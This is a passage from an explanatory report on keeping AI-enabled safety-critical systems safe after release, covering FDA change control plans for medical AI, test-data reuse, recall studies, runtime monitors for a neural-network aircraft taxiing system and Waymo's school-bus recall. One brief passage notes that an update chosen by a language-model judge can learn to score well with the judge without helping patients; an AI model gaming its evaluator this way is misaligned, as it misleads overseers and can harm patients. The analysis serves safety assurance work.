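| Skin lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
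| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The ventilator software shows how strict the scheme is. The maker had listed the change in its plan, but when it retrained the model, it had to use a different method to establish the right answers. The FDA had never assessed that method, so its authorisation did not cover the retrained model.

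*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the maker had to check that the update did not perform unacceptably worse than the previous version for any subgroup it examined.

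### Why a test set wears out

A company whose model fails a test will want to retrain it and test it again. Test cases with a reliable diagnosis are expensive, so the company will be tempted to reuse the ones it has.

In the patient monitor example, a model has to detect at least 890 of the 1,000 emergencies to pass. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%, or somewhat less if the models are similar and tend to miss the same emergencies. The company would then release the model that passed by luck, with a test report that looked sound.

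Repeated attempts would cause this problem even with fresh data each time. Reusing the test data adds a second problem, because the developers learn from the results. Suppose they find that most missed emergencies are slow bleeds after surgery, so they add more recordings of slow bleeds to the training data, and the next version scores higher. Part of the improvement is real, but they have also adjusted the model to the mix of emergencies in this test set. If the set contains very few heart rhythm emergencies, the model could get worse at detecting them with little effect on its score.

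The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting. It warns that once information from a test set has reached the developers, the set is no longer a true test set in the strictest sense. The book suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one for development.

A company that cannot afford new data can raise the pass mark instead. If it expects to run 20 tests and divides the permitted chance of error equally among them, a model has to detect 899 emergencies instead of 890. But the higher mark also blocks more good updates. A model exactly as sensitive as the original would pass fewer than six times in ten, compared with nearly nine in ten under the lower mark. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures that limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable change over the whole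 series. In the paper's experiments, these procedures approved a higher proportion of acceptable changes than existing methods did.

Updates are harder to approve when the patient population changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the data distribution stays the same. A model can therefore pass a test on old data because it suits the patients of three years ago, even if it does not suit current ones. The FDA does not forbid reusing test data, but it asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about the data and how they will add or substitute newer cases.

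### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used the scheme. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

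They also checked what makers and the FDA disclose about the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90%, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. Most of the notification plans relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, while 33% used messages in the software. A nurse is more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual. These figures show only whether a summary mentions each element, so a hospital may know that a protocol exists without knowing the pass mark a modification must meet.

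### What recalls show

A recall in the United States can mean correcting a product, for instance with a software update, as well as removing it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

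Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall compared with other companies' devices. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a company with many units in use has more chances to discover a fault, so a recall can be a sign of better monitoring.

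Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices from the same FDA list, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Much of that gap disappeared once they adjusted for other differences. For a typical device, they estimated a one-year recall probability of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. The difference between products with and without hardware was clearer. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI.

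Few recalls of AI-enabled medical devices have been attributed to software changes in the research reviewed here. A high number would have been a reason to make updates harder. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded root cause. Software design accounted for 68 of them (42%). The paper's summary describes software changes as a substantial contributor, but its table lists only seven recalls (4%) under software design changes or poor control of software changes. Another 37 were still under investigation. The low count doesn't show that updates are safe, because it could simply reflect how rarely the devices are updated.

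The recall data cannot yet show whether plans make devices safer. At the recall rates in these studies, two or three of the 43 devices with plans would be recalled, which is too few to compare with devices without plans.

### The case for the scheme, and the objections

Supporters of advance approval mainly expect it to speed up improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would benefit patients. But there is little evidence that plans save time. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* reports that outsiders can tell little about whether the scheme delivers the promised efficiency.

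A better argument for advance approval is that the company has to choose its limits before it sees the results. By the time a retrained model is ready, the company has spent money on it. Someone will argue that 88% sensitivity is good enough, but the plan already sets the pass mark. European law has adopted a similar idea, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the FDA's version as the most developed model outside the EU.

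Critics can object that the scheme leaves too much to the maker. The FDA approves the methods and pass marks, but the maker runs the tests, and nobody at the agency has to read the results before the update reaches patients. When the maker next applies for something else, the FDA expects a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to re-examine them.

Ordinary applications also rely largely on the maker's own tests, though, and under a plan the maker has to produce the same evidence and keep it on file. Inspectors can read those files, and a company that broke its plan would risk losing the right to sell the device. Inspections and the threat of this penalty are a reasonable safeguard against dishonest companies. They are a less convincing safeguard against honest mistakes, which a reviewer might have caught before release and an inspector may find only years later.

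Independent testing would help most where the evidence is easiest to distort, such as when a company selects an update because a language model, acting as a judge, rated its output highly. A model can learn to score well with the judge without becoming better for patients, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that companies document an independent clinical evaluation of such updates.

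*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that test results for one trained version do not describe the next, even if the maker produces both with the same procedure. This supports the FDA's recommendation to test every version. The paper also notes that the FDA does not explicitly ask how often a maker's retraining procedure produces a model that fails. That failure rate would be useful because a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

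Evidence from after release is weaker still. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, but a maker can answer its questions by explaining why it needs no special plan for measuring performance in use. Reports of problems are a poor substitute for these measurements. Ren and colleagues searched a US database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no entry for 826 of the 903 devices. The devices with no entry included 22 of the 43 that had been recalled.

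Monitoring every device closely would be expensive, and some carry little risk. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes concentrating monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm a patient, and leaving the rest to the general safety rules. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide which devices are unpredictable, and a model that seemed stable when the FDA authorised it may not remain stable.

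### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has so far done more to describe such monitoring than to require it. Its 2025 draft guidance covers the whole life of an AI device and, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses monitoring plans to detect drift and deal with safety problems after release. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that the guidance was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. New quality rules for all medical devices took effect in February 2026 and bring US requirements closer to an international standard. But the FDA considers them substantially similar to the old rules, so they are unlikely to make companies start measuring their devices' accuracy in hospitals.

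The agency also published a discussion paper in 2026 on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the FDA suggests makers could repeat a device's benchmark tests after modifying it, and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. Repeating a benchmark could reveal that performance has dropped. But a fixed benchmark, like any other test set, becomes less informative with reuse, and it cannot show whether a hospital's patients have changed.

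## An aircraft taxiing by camera under a runtime monitor

A hospital may take a week or more to find out that its sepsis model has become less accurate. An aircraft taxiing at 25 knots covers 13 metres a second, so if its steering software fails, equipment on board has to detect the failure and respond within moments.

TaxiNet, a research system that Boeing supplied to several teams, steers an aircraft along a runway using a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft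 stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Aviation's usual methods cannot show that such a network is safe. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, partly by tracing code to requirements and checking that their tests exercise all the code. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. None of those parameters corresponds to a requirement, and a few test images can exercise all the code without showing how the network will respond to a new image.

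### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a way of using a component that nobody can fully verify. The system has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, here the neural network and its steering
- monitors that check whether the aircraft is still safe
- switching logic that decides when to intervene
- a trusted fallback, such as braking to a stop

The untrusted controller steers the aircraft as long as the monitors detect no problem. If they detect one, the switching logic hands control to the fallback. Engineers can verify the other three parts by conventional means, so the safety argument depends much more on those parts than on the network. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this arrangement.

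A monitor can examine the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, or the state of the aircraft, such as its position on the runway. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that the monitors and the fallback have to be easier to verify than the network; otherwise they only shift the verification problem. They are easier to verify for taxiing, because satellite navigation can give an independent position and braking is simple. A system that has to recognise pedestrians has no equally simple independent check.

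### The 2020 demonstration

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built such a system around a taxiing network for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Three of its monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity readings from GPS. Small errors accumulate in this sum, so a second monitor periodically corrected it. This second monitor found the centreline with traditional edge detection, and it took over if GPS failed. The third used acceleration measurements when neither of the others was available. The software continually selected the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence.

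The switching logic chose between normal, slow and halt settings by predicting where the aircraft would end up if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after a temporary problem. The team generated the switching software from a formal specification, with a proof that the two matched.

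To produce failures, the team trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then steered at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and then steered at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration showed that the arrangement can work but not how reliably, because Cofer gives no number of runs and no rate of unnecessary stops. The proof covers the switching logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates fed into it.

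### Flight tests since then

Later flight tests mostly concerned collision avoidance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network trained by trial and error in simulation to plan a route around another aircraft. The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and in most of the failures the two aircraft had started too close together. The team demonstrated it in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft, at an airport in Washington state. The team concludes that a system with so many failures also needs an assurance monitor.

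Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration with such a monitor. The software predicted the other aircraft's path, compared it with the plans from the network and a conventional planner, and selected a plan that kept the two aircraft apart. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of Boeing's network also found an unintentional defect. In some encounters at the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from the one approaching it.

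NASA has applied the same principles to drones over cities. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which the safety software ran independently of the autopilot, assessed risk in flight, and could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor can check the camera images for conditions missing from the training data. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a taxiing network on 40,000 simulated images, all from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, the network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

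Their monitor used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. It was trained only on images from clear mornings, so it reconstructs those well and images from rainy afternoons badly. The difference between the original and the reconstruction can therefore serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is, though someone still has to choose the score that sets off the alarm.

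The researchers set that threshold from test runs in varied weather. For each run in which the network failed, they recorded the score when its error first exceeded 7 degrees or 1.3 metres. Suppose there are 99 such scores and the threshold is the fifth lowest. If the next failure comes from the same mix of conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, where the monitor would miss the failure. The researchers can set the threshold without knowing why the network failed, but they need enough recorded failures. With only nine, even using the lowest score as the threshold would leave a 10% chance of a miss.

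Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and with the limit at 5% or higher the monitor hardly ever stopped an aircraft whose network was working. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so fewer than one stop in five was unnecessary. The guarantee no longer holds if the weather in service differs from that in the test runs.

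Results for landing are much worse. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during an approach. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. The second compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the network. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

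| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network activity | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 39% of the images that the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system. When they added mild random noise to the images, the network still got 68% of them right, yet the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected practically all of them. When they applied a medium-strength frosted-glass blur instead, the same monitor caught fewer than one in six errors.

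Whether an image is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that clouds made little difference to TaxiNet. In bright morning light, however, the network treated a painted stripe at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the stripe was too faint to cause trouble, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting point.

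They therefore trained a detector to recognise images from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, whether or not the images looked unusual. Across five airports, two of which the detector had not seen in training, it flagged 98.0% of the dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. A stricter threshold flagged 99.2% of the dangerous images but reduced overall accuracy to 89.8%. At San Francisco on a clear evening, the stricter threshold increased the share of dangerous images flagged from 99.4% to 99.9% but reduced overall accuracy from 84.8% to 72.3%, almost entirely because of extra false alarms.

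*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) takes a different approach. It adapts a method from satellite navigation to check how well the runway points located by a network fit together. The check distinguished normal predictions from artificial ones that placed points 184 metres too far forward, but an error that moved every point consistently could still pass.

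### Switching early enough

A correct alarm does not help if the fallback can no longer prevent the accident. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an aircraft starting too close to the runway's edge ran off the runway in all lighting conditions, because it could not turn sharply enough to recover.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 12 metres per second, about 23 knots, and points 7 degrees away from the runway's direction. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared:

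stopping distance = 12² / (2 × 2) = 36 metres

sideways movement while stopping = 36 × sin 7° = 4.4 metres

If the brakes take a second to act, the aircraft moves another 1.5 metres sideways, for a total of 5.9. The limit in the simulation by Sinha and colleagues was six metres from the centreline, so an aircraft would have to start braking almost as soon as it left it. At half the speed, it would move only 1.8 metres sideways before stopping, which is why Cofer's system had a slow setting as well as a halt.

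An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the way of one that is landing, so it should not brake at the first doubtful image. Cofer's team made minimizing unnecessary stops a requirement.

Some systems have to prepare the fallback before anything goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road and would land if its vision failed. Their controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a path to a safe landing place on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the vision had failed, came down on the road.

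### From a position error to an accident

Denney and Pai (2024) use a bow-tie diagram in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* to connect these parts to the risk of an accident. The diagram has causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the possible accidents on the right. The barriers between them are safeguards that can interrupt the sequence.

In the taxiing example, the sequence starts when the controller malfunctions or something obscures the runway markings. The hazard is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than permitted. The barriers against this are runtime monitoring, redundant equipment and switching away from the faulty controller or network. If they fail, emergency braking can still stop the aircraft from running off the side of the runway.

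A simpler, invented chain has two barriers. The network makes a dangerous position error in one taxi out of 1,000. The monitor misses 5% of these errors, and the aircraft then drifts out of its permitted band. The fallback is an emergency brake with its own position sensor, which acts when the aircraft leaves the band and fails 1% of the time. The aircraft runs off the runway only if both barriers fail:

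1/1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 in 10 million taxis

The target is one in a million, so the system passes. Suppose records from service then show that the monitor misses 20% of position errors:

1/1,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 2 in a million taxis

The risk is now twice the target, though there has probably been no accident. Even at this higher rate, there is an 82% chance of no accident in 100,000 taxis.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that the barriers fail independently, so that the brake is as reliable when the monitor has missed an error as it is otherwise. A shared cause of failure would break that assumption. For example, if the monitor and the brake's sensor used the same camera, ice on the lens could disable both. If this happened in one out of 100 position errors, it would by itself cause ten accidents in a million taxis, 20 times the original estimate.

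The assumption also fails if the brake engages only when the monitor signals it, as the fallback does in the basic run-time assurance design. Every error the monitor misses then leads to an accident, so there are at least 50 accidents in a million. Cofer's use of GPS, a camera and acceleration sensors reduces the chance of a shared failure, although one of the monitors, like the network, still depended on camera images.

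### Revising the estimate in use

Denney and Pai use a form of Bayesian updating that starts with the successes and failures in tests before release and adds those recorded in service. If the monitor in the invented example missed 5 of 100 errors in tests and 20 of 100 in service, the combined miss rate is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, and the risk is 1.25 in a million.

This calculation treats all 200 errors as independent and equally likely to be missed. A week of fog could produce a cluster of related misses, which would carry too much weight. If the monitor has become worse since the tests, the true miss rate is nearer 20% than 12.5%, and the old results make the system look safer than it is.

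In Denney and Pai's example, people cause the change. A barrier disconnects the neural network when the markings are obscured, and it worked in 24 of 32 tests. To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operators let the network steer longer before the barrier disconnects it. Judged by the original requirement, the barrier then fails in 4 of 10 taxis. Its estimated reliability drops from 75% to 71%, the estimated frequency of obscured markings rises from 5% to 6.7%, and the probability of running off the runway rises from 16 to 24 in a million.

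The official risk category stays the same because each category covers a wide range. Denney and Pai therefore also calculate the ratio of the new risk to the approved risk, which is 1.49 here. When the operators also delay the emergency brake, the risk reaches 240 in a million, or 15 times the approved level. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for this gradual loss of safety margin through small changes that each seem harmless. They also insist that operators keep counting failures by the original requirement, since a relaxed definition would hide the change.

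The figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence of a real decline. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing in four or more of ten taxis. The example also counts the other six taxis as successes for the barrier, even though its revised estimate of how often the markings are obscured treats them as visible in those taxis. If the barrier was needed only four times and failed each time, its estimated reliability would be 24 out of 36, or 67%.

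### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to keep checking their safety cases against data from use. They do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a breached threshold means the claim is false, but that a claim can also be false without a breach.

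The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fallback, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. It does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

In the two-barrier example, the risk reaches one in a million when the monitor misses 10% of position errors. The safety case could therefore include the claim that the monitor misses no more than 10%, and more than ten misses in 100 errors would breach the threshold. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would breach it about 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would breach it about 99% of the time. Collecting 100 errors takes about 100,000 taxis, so operators would have to pool records from many aircraft, as companies do for road fleets. They would also have to reconstruct each aircraft's true path, because the monitor doesn't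 record the errors it misses.

A count of 20 misses disproves the claim about the monitor but doesn't affect the claim that the brake fails only 1% of the time. The overall claim, that accidents stay below one in a million, depends on both, so it is no longer fully supported, and engineers have to fix either the monitor or the argument. For example, if new tests showed that the brake fails only 0.4% of the time, the risk would be 0.8 in a million even with the weaker monitor.

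In the meantime the company can restrict use. The extreme case, according to Ratiu and colleagues, is grounding the whole fleet. UL 4600 also requires companies to record the product version for each measurement and to review the indicators when they update the software. Otherwise a good record from an old version could hide a regression in the new one.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Ratiu and colleagues consider the objection that no set of indicators can be enough for a complex system in a changing world. Indicators, like the warehouse robot's list of assumptions, may cover only what engineers have already thought of.

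Few engineers would have thought to count how often the network followed the painted stripe at the side of the runway instead of the centreline. But an indicator for the aircraft's true distance from the centreline would have shown the resulting deviations, whatever their cause. Indicators can therefore reveal unforeseen causes, but only if somebody has foreseen the effect. For example, a company that measured only distance from the centreline would miss a rise in needless stops in front of landing aircraft.

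Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators to check the first. One counts accidents in which no lower-level indicator was breached. Another counts cases in which a high-level claim failed while every indicator beneath it looked normal. Both show that something is missing, though the accident count does so only after someone may have been hurt. The objection is a good reason not to treat green indicators as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify abandoning them.

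### What aviation regulators expect

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that the proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that EASA will address reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Boeing's collision-avoidance network, later. An aircraft that taxied without a pilot involved would probably also fall outside this first proposal. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

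In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says the framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use. A model in service would therefore stay the same until its developers issued a new version. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA includes performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) in the evidence it expects.

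In the United States, much of the work has gone through standards committees. NASA (2024) reported that it was working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a draft standard for machine learning. A joint US and European committee is preparing another, AS6983. Cofer's 2023 outline of AS6983 mainly covers work before release, such as showing that the training data represent the operational design domain and that small input changes do not cause large output changes. He expects simple networks with a few numerical inputs to meet these requirements first, and considers networks that process camera images still too complex for the most critical uses.

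According to Cofer (2020), ASTM F3269-17's developers hoped the FAA would accept the monitors and the fallback as sufficient protection, so that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex software being monitored without having the aircraft recertified. This would give manufacturers more freedom than the FDA's change control plans, which list the permitted changes in advance. For a network that processes camera images, it would require far better monitors than the ones Dario and colleagues tested.

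## A software update that made robotaxis pass school buses

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, replaced the driving software in about 3,000 robotaxis in less than two weeks to fix a fault that an earlier update had caused. It filed the recall three weeks later. By contrast, aviation regulators usually have to recertify an aircraft when its maker changes safety-critical software.

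When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Driving past is a hazard even when the road looks clear, because children may be about to cross and the bus can hide them until they step out.

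### How two acceptable parts became unsafe together

Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. The fault involved two parts of the software. One moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The other predicts what nearby road users intend to do.

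The rule against obstructing was already in the software and had caused no trouble before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software made predictions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

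Waymo does not explain what was wrong with the predictions. One plausible error is that the software predicted that a stopped bus was about to pull out. A robotaxi that had stopped opposite the bus on a narrow street would then seem to be blocking it. With a city bus, moving aside might be the right response.

| Prediction | Rule against obstructing | What the car does at a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
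| Bus will stay | On | Waits |
| Bus is about to leave | Off | Waits, although the prediction is wrong |
| Bus is about to leave | On | Drives on |

Each part could have passed its own tests. The rule works if engineers test it with correct predictions, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate than the old one on average even if it was worse for school buses, which are a tiny share of traffic. But the rule was safe only if the software never predicted that a loading school bus was about to leave. The August release broke that assumption without changing the rule.

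Waymo changed the software to put staying still for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. This is better than only correcting the predictions, because a similar prediction error should no longer set the car moving. The fix still depends on the car recognising that the bus is loading.

### What a regression test needed

The filing does not describe the tests that the August release passed, but the fault is clear enough to infer what a regression test would have needed to catch it. The test would have had to run the complete software, with the new predictions and the old rule working together, and continue until the bus folded its stop arm back in. The cars drove on after stopping or slowing down, so a test that recorded a pass and ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault.

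The test scenes had to include positions where the car might appear to be in the way, such as facing the bus, coming out of a side street, or waiting in front of an ambulance. Any movement past the bus before its stop arm folded in had to count as a failure. If engineers had counted only collisions, the faulty release would probably have passed, since Waymo knows of no collision that the fault caused.

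A company with a large fleet can build such a test by running the old and new software on the same recorded encounters and comparing the results. If the fault appears in one encounter out of 1,000, about 3,000 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Blad quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. A few weeks of recordings might therefore have been enough. Engineers could also have counted how often each version classified a waiting car as an obstruction. A rise in that number would have been a warning even in scenes where the robotaxi remained stopped.

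A staged rollout would have been much less likely to reveal the fault than the wider release was. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations issued over seven weeks, when most of the fleet had the new software. If 5% of the cars had used that software for four weeks first, their expected number of citations would have been 0.3.

### From the first event to the repair

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the first known event |
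|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release | |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix | 38 |
| 5 November | The fix reaches the first cars | 44 |
| 17 November | The fix reaches the last cars | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
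| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

The decision took 38 days and the repair another 18. Waymo's staff recognised only in hindsight that the event of 22 September was the first of its kind. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms and found the cause. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles over the 56 days.

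The fix took 12 days to reach every car because Waymo released it in stages, which is a reasonable precaution when a fix is rushed. Temporarily restricting the cars near school buses, or rolling back to the software from before 20 August, would have reduced the danger sooner, but the filing mentions neither option.

### Field monitoring, a news video and bus cameras

Three sources of evidence revealed the problem. One was Waymo's field monitoring, which recorded the first known event, which had not led to a citation, and later the rise in similar events. Only Waymo could have supplied both, because no one else has data from every car. But the company took weeks to understand the cause.

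A video from Atlanta prompted NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus and along its left side while students were getting off. Waymo's first known event happened on the same day, but the filing does not name the place, so it may or may not be the same incident. NHTSA knew of only the Atlanta incident when it opened its investigation, but thought it highly likely that there had been others, given how far the fleet drives.

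Most of the public evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police mail a citation to the owner of any vehicle that passes a bus illegally. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. About 0.3% of them were for Waymo cars, and nobody had noticed a pattern. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, bus drivers had reported nothing either, and the district reviewed its footage only because of the Atlanta incident.

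It found 12 violations by late October and wrote to Waymo on 29 October, the day before the company decided on the urgent fix. The count had reached 19 by 20 November.

The cameras also recorded violations that the recalled fault does not seem to explain. The first came in the first week of school in August, weeks before Waymo deployed the faulty release widely. Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations must have had another cause or one Waymo had not established.

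Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. He points out that many of the cars did not visibly stop or slow down, and at least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The recall filing covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", but a car that never slowed may have failed to recognise the bus's signals.

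Bus cameras are particularly valuable for detecting that kind of failure because they are independent of the car's software. If the software does not recognise a stop arm, it may not record a violation either, so the company's monitoring could miss the event.

### Violations after the update

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that it had updated its software to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses. In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district reported 19 violations and said that five of them happened after that assurance. In one of those five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

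These five violations are only weak evidence that the repair failed. The latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. But the violations do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

Later violations are harder to excuse. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief on a 1 December video of a Waymo car passing a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. On 19 December, another Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

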